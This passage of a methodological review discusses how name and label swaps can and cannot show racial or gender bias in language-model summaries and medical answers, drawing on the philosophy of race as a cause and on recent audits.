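Swapping names within the same race and gender shows how much a model's output changes with any new name, which running the same prompt twice does not show. *EQUITRIAGE* tested this by replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". Only a larger or more consistent effect from swapping names across groups would point to race or gender.

Seshadri and colleagues made this comparison for models that rank résumés against a job advert. Swapping names within a group pushed résumés out of the top places about as often as swapping names between groups did. Formatting could matter even more. Replacing line breaks with spaces made one model drop 73% of its top five résumés from those places. They didn't run either test on summaries.

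Nghiem and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the name effects they found depend on race. Across 3.2 million pairs of names, large changes were less common between names of the same race than between names of different races. But all applicants of the same race shared a surname (Washington for Black applicants, Schwartz for white, Vazquez for Hispanic and Yang for Asian), so a swap within a race changed only the first name, while a swap between races changed both.

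Larger edits can change a model's answers more often, even when the edits are harmless. Yang and colleagues found that a Llama model changed its answer about home care 6% of the time when a harmless paraphrase changed 5% of a medical case, and 14% of the time when the paraphrase changed 60%. Changing two names might therefore have a larger effect than changing one, whatever race the names suggest. Nghiem and colleagues used 40 first names for each group but only one surname for each race, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of race from the effect of a particular surname.

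Other studies use more controls. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), which also concerns ranking, includes pairs of names from the same group, pairs of equally common names, and invented words such as "Zephyrox". *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each name swap with 20 random word substitutions of the same length.

Random substitutions are a useful control only if the analysis compares them properly with name swaps. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, a name swap wins if it changes the model's decision and at least one of 20 random substitutions does not. A win rate above 55% counts as evidence of a systematic effect. But if name swaps and random substitutions each changed 60% of decisions independently, name swaps would still win about 60% of the time, despite having no special effect. Subtracting the rate of changed decisions for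 random substitutions from the rate for name swaps would correctly give zero.

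## What changing a race or gender cue can and cannot show

Suppose a model's summaries change when "white" becomes "Black", even after a researcher has used many names, added a neutral sentence as a control and measured the noise floor. Some philosophers and social scientists would still question whether race caused the change, because they doubt that anyone can change a person's race without changing anything else about them.

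### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Experiments usually identify a cause by changing one thing and holding the others fixed. A doctor can give or withhold a drug, but nobody can assign a person a race. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) traces the debate over studying race as a cause to an older disagreement about whether race is a fixed trait or something that societies construct. The outline of a later lecture, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), adds two problems. Nearly everything in a person's life happens after they acquire a race, so a researcher who holds income fixed may be holding fixed something that race has already affected. Racial categories are also unstable, so "changing race" can mean different things in different places.

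Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, examine the assumption behind such experiments with a well-known example. In the 1970s, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to competitive departments. A causal model of this has two equations:

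$$D=f(S)\qquad A=g(S,D)$$

Sex $S$ affects the choice of department $D$, and both affect admission $A$. To isolate the direct effect of sex, a researcher sets $D$ to one department for everyone and switches $S$ from male to female. This works only if the equations for $D$ and $A$ describe separate mechanisms, so that changing one leaves the other intact, an assumption called modularity.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex, as a social status, does not satisfy it, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what the status is. For example, if people expect women to study some subjects and men others, that expectation helps make "woman" the social category it is. A variable with all such expectations removed would describe bodies and would no longer explain why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong.

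In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes the same argument about race. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and walks around New York. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for identification. The sketch looks like an experiment that isolates the effect of race, since only Murphy's apparent race has changed.

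Kohler-Hausmann accepts that tests like this can reveal discrimination, but denies that they isolate race. If two job applicants, one Black and one white, each list a high school diploma, an employer who knows about segregated schooling may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school. A researcher could name a mostly white school on both résumés, but that would prompt other assumptions about the Black applicant. There is no neutral way to list the diploma, because the applicant's race affects what it means to the reader.

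In her view, such tests are persuasive because most people agree that applicants with these qualifications deserve the same treatment. The experiment cannot provide that moral judgement. She gives the example of a man and a woman who apply for a job wearing identical skirts. Whether rejecting only the man is discrimination depends on what people think employers may fairly expect men and women to wear.

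### The effect of a cue

A common reply is that these experiments don't need to change anyone's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the perception of a trait instead of the trait itself. For example, an experimenter can change what race an employer thinks an applicant is, even though the applicant's race is fixed.

Sen and Wasow divide race into elements, some of which a researcher can vary, and describe two study designs. One exposes people to a racial cue, as a test with names or labels does. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element. A test of summaries could use the second design to compare Black speakers who use many features of African American English with those who use few.

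Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that a name is a signal of race and not a part of it. To find out whether authenticity raises the price of a painting, nobody can turn an original into a forgery, but a researcher can tell some buyers that it is one. The test is informative because such statements are usually reliable outside the experiment. In the same way, a researcher can give a model the signal $s$ that normally accompanies one category and the signal $s'$ that normally accompanies another, and compare the average outcomes:

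$$\text{effect of the signal}=E[Y(s)]-E[Y(s')]$$

Here $Y(s)$ is the outcome under signal $s$, for example whether a summary mentions hard work. Weinberger argues that this test can detect discrimination even if race is a social construct, because it does not require defining race apart from society. But the signal must reliably indicate race. The economists who ran a well-known 2004 experiment with job applications first surveyed people about the names, and dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not reliably recognise them as Black names.

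A test can also remove a cue instead of changing it. Weinberger describes a study that compared traffic stops made during the day with stops made at night, on the assumption that police could not see a driver's race in the dark. A similar test would compare summaries of an original transcript with summaries of a version without racial cues, although deleting the cues often changes the transcript's meaning too.

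Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), answer that studying exposure to a cue is different from studying perception of race. They imagine a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. If the woman wears a pointed hat, they see a witch casting a spell, and if she wears a flat one, they see someone talking to herself. The hat changes what they think she is doing, so it would be misleading to say they saw two kinds of people perform the same action.

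Names can also change beliefs about more than race. The 2024 paper cites studies in which Black names changed people's beliefs about class and criminal records. A researcher might state everyone's income to remove the beliefs about class, but that treats class as separate from race, which is a substantive claim. The paper recommends that researchers state what they think a perception of race includes and which differences in treatment they consider unfair, but it does not reject such experiments.

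The effect of a cue is unusually easy to measure in a language model. A researcher can change one word, keep every other word the same and run both versions thousands of times, without earlier runs affecting later ones. The result describes one model's summaries of certain documents under a certain prompt. The researcher can call it an effect of race only after also showing that the model associates the cue with the intended group and that other cues for that group have similar effects. Calling it bias requires an explanation of why the summaries should have been the same.

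### Being followed in a shop

Some summaries should not be the same. Take an invented speaker who says:

> I only went in for a birthday card for my niece. The guard came round every aisle behind me, and I've been using that shop for ten years. So I kept my hands where he could see them, paid, and said goodnight to him. My dad taught me that.

A researcher adds "The interviewee is a Black man" to one prompt and "The interviewee is a white man" to the other. These are four pairs of summaries that a model might write:

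| Pair | With "Black man" | With "white man" | Same? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event kept | "A guard followed him round a familiar shop. He kept his hands in view and stayed polite, as his father had taught him." | The same | Yes | Yes |
| Event lost | "He bought his niece a card and was polite to the staff." | The same | Yes | No |
| Meaning made clearer | "A guard followed him round a familiar shop. His father had prepared him for this kind of suspicion." | "A guard followed him round a familiar shop. He stayed polite, as his father had taught him." | No | Yes |
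| Hostility added | "He resents shop staff." | "He was patient with a rude guard." | No | No |

If the speaker is Black, many American readers will recognise the father's advice as a lesson in staying safe when people suspect you because of your race. A summary that mentions the suspicion conveys his meaning better than one that mentions only good manners. If the speaker is white, the advice could still be about suspicion, perhaps of young men or poor people, but there is less reason to think so. The race label therefore adds relevant information, as it might for a human reader.

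The summary should still be cautious. The man never says why the guard followed him, so "He experienced racism" would add a claim he didn't make. If he later mentions that guards never follow his white colleagues, the text would support the stronger wording. The same kind of inference can go badly wrong. In the study by Subbiah and colleagues, a model turned a Black speaker's limited contact with white people into "hatred".

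A test that counts every difference as bias would pass a pair of summaries that both leave out the guard, because they are perfectly consistent, even though the guard is the reason the man told the story. It would also fail a pair whose differences make the meaning of the event clearer.

Swapping the label also creates a speaker who doesn't exist. If the man interviewed is Black, readers can check the summary labelled "Black man" against what he meant, and could even ask him. They can't do this for the summary labelled "white man", because no white man told this story. Putting every label on every interview is still a good way to measure the effect of the labels.

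Researchers could reduce the problem by having readers mark, before any model runs, the passages whose meaning depends on the speaker's race or gender. It might then be legitimate for the summary to describe the guard differently when the cue changes, but it would be hard to justify mentioning the niece in only one version. Readers will disagree about some passages, but researchers would at least be stating their standard of fair treatment openly, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recommend.

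### Sensitivity, inaccuracy and harm

A model is sensitive to a cue if changing the cue alters its summaries by more than random variation and neutral edits do. A summary is inaccurate if it misrepresents its source. It is harmful if it leaves someone worse off, or demeans or stereotypes a group. People often call all three "bias", but evidence of one does not establish the others.

A researcher can measure sensitivity by comparing summaries with each other, without reading the source. Finding an inaccuracy requires comparing a summary with the source, but one summary is enough. The pair that leaves out the guard is inaccurate but not sensitive to the label, while the pair that makes his behaviour clearer is sensitive to the label but not inaccurate.

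Expert readers in the life-story study rated the accuracy of only the baseline summaries, so the study cannot show whether the fall in growth themes for Black men made the lists less accurate. The models named growth for so many people that some baseline lists may have credited men with growth they never described. In those cases, adding the label would have removed an error, but it would still be unfair to correct the error only for Black men.

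*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested medical answers rather than summaries. It gave six models 150 questions from US medical licensing exams, asking each question once without demographic information and six times with an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

This figure measures sensitivity to the whole opening, including the age. The program used 45 whenever a question did not begin with an age, even if the case was about a newborn. It also put the opening in front of a question about the statistics of a cancer study. The researchers describe the method as "a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention". Comparing the six openings with each other would give a better estimate of the effect of race and sex, because every version would have the same age and an added sentence.

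A changed answer may be a new mistake, a corrected mistake or one wrong answer in place of another. Sex is also relevant to some medical questions. Purkayastha and colleagues separately checked the models' explanations for stereotypes. OpenBioLLM changed its answers most often, but GLM's explanations had the most stereotypes. The evidence on stereotypes is weak because GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, made all of those judgements, no clinician checked them, and 1,932 of its 3,128 flags were in a category called "Other".

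Evidence of harm has to come from outside the summaries. Kim and colleagues point out that officials who read summaries are less likely to encounter an argument if the summary drops it. That is plausible, but they measured only the summaries, not officials' decisions. An experiment could give officials either version of a summary and record what they decide. Representational harm does not depend on a decision, but showing it still requires an argument about what the wording implies. For example, saying that a woman "manages despite her illness" may be demeaning or simply true, depending on the record.

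### What a 2026 audit of newer models found

The most thorough recent audit also concerns medical answers. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in November 2026, some with several settings, for 24 configurations in total. Each model read about a patient in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. The patient was a man or a woman of one of four races, which the prompt either stated or implied with a name. Young and Matthews compared the responses for each patient with those for a white man with the same case.

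None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Correcting within each configuration instead left six significant differences, all of them a higher pain rating or more opioids for a Black patient. The largest of these differences in pain ratings was 0.17 points.

Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence, which can show that any difference is small. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. On 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings passed this test with a limit of a quarter of a point. For the decision to offer an opioid, nine of 238 differences failed with a limit of ten percentage points. Young and Matthews detected no difference in those nine, but they don't take this as proof that there is none.

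They also used six cases of their own, too few for this method to produce a significant result even if every case had shown the same bias. With six cases, a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/64, or 0.031, and correcting for the seven comparisons with the white man raises that minimum to 0.22.

The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. The white man received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. A hospital that switched models could therefore change everyone's treatment much more than changing a patient's race or sex did within any one model.

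This is good evidence against large racial differences in how the models rate pain, but much weaker evidence about summaries. The models filled in a few fixed fields and added a one-sentence explanation, which Young and Matthews saved but did not analyse. Two models could give the same rating while one wrote "reports severe pain" and the other wrote "claims severe pain".

### Why finding no difference does not clear a model

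Sometimes a task leaves no room for bias to appear. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case, and two of the four models repeated that number in every response. A copied number cannot vary with race, so the researchers removed the rating before the main tests. In those tests, nine of 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered it to anyone else more often. A prompt that asks for a summary of someone's job titles and dates would also show little about how a model describes people.

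A label may also have no effect because the model has already responded to the same information in the text. Suppose a model mentions growth in its summaries of 80% of the stories it associates with white men and 50% of those it associates with Black men. If a transcript mentions a Black church and a racist landlord, the model may mention growth 50% of the time with or without the label "Black man", even though it is strongly biased. The label "white man" might reveal the bias, but the transcript might outweigh it.

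Young and Matthews suggest that models may also respond more cautiously to an explicit label than to an indirect cue, and cite research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. Their own tests with names did not reveal a hidden bias, but a name does not indicate how a patient talks.

Adding random errors to a text would not show whether a model responds to dialect. Kim and colleagues put spelling and grammar mistakes into some of the weaker public comments, about two for every 100 words, and found a negligible effect on the summaries. African American English can identify its speaker but a misspelled word usually does not, so a model could ignore such mistakes and still describe speakers of the dialect differently.

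Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage in which models wrongly changed a patient's priority because of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not because of race. If poverty or discrimination makes these circumstances more common in one group, that group will suffer more of the errors. Changing only the word "Black" would not reveal this, because the circumstances stay the same in both versions.

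Finally, changing a race or gender cue cannot reveal a failure that affects every group at the same rate. Suppose a model omits childhood abuse from 60% of the summaries of people who describe it, whatever their race or gender. If 30 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men describe abuse, the model omits it for 18 women and 6 men, but changing the gender label would not change the 60% rate. The deaths and abuse missing from the life-story summaries may be a failure of this kind. It could be found only by comparing the summaries with the interviews, and it would be a serious fault even if it affected as many men as women.

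### From the tests to current models and real use

Most of the evidence about summaries comes from older or smaller models. The life-story study and the large résumé study used 2024 models. The commercial models in the pain audit were small versions from 2025 (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), though the audit also included Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open model released in October 2026.

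Results can change between generations of models. The 50 clinician-written cases come from an earlier study that found significant differences in treatment between racial and gender groups with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Newer models showed almost none on the same cases, although the two studies used different methods. Newer models may also omit fewer painful events or follow dialect better, but researchers would have to test that on summaries.

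Short documents are another limitation. Each participant gave several interviews between 2008 and 2017, but the life-story summaries covered only one part of the first. A psychologist might want a summary of all the interviews. In a document that long, a small preference for certain events could matter more, or the effect of an event's position could hide it.

Evidence from English may not apply to other languages. The test with Dutch requests found little bias in the summaries, but those requests were short. In languages where adjectives and verbs agree with a person's gender, a gender swap changes many more words, so a neutral control would need to change as many. Racial categories also differ between countries, so a label that means something to an American reader may be the wrong cue to test elsewhere. Wasow and Sen cite research in which skin tone explained more economic variation in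 Haiti than ethnic and racial categories did, while the categories played a larger role in Guatemala.

Changing a speaker's gender can also change their apparent sexual orientation. Suppose a story contains the phrase "he and his husband". Changing it to "she and her husband" turns a gay man into a woman married to a man, while "she and her wife" keeps the couple same-sex but also changes the spouse's gender. Weinberger discusses the same ambiguity in a legal case about a man whose employer fired him for being married to a man. The facts do not determine which version is the right comparison, because that depends on whether the researcher regards sexual orientation as part of gender.

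A deployed system can behave differently from the model it uses. Kim and colleagues tested general-purpose models because outside researchers cannot access the customised systems that US agencies use for public comments. They suggest that a deployed system may be less likely to treat people differently if its underlying model does not. But an agency might add instructions, or a search step that chooses which passages the model reads, and either could introduce bias. The security certification for these systems does not assess fairness.

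When Young and Matthews turned on reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. Differences between patients changed less than that, but the result supports their advice to test each configuration an organisation uses.

People who read the summaries bring their own assumptions. If an employer assumes that a Black applicant's diploma comes from a worse school, as in Kohler-Hausmann's example, identical summaries will not lead to equal treatment. To measure how much summarising adds to this inequality, researchers could give some readers the full transcripts and others only the summaries, and vary the speaker's stated race in both groups. If race affected decisions more among those who read only the summaries, summarising would have made the inequality worse, even if the summaries were the same for every stated race.
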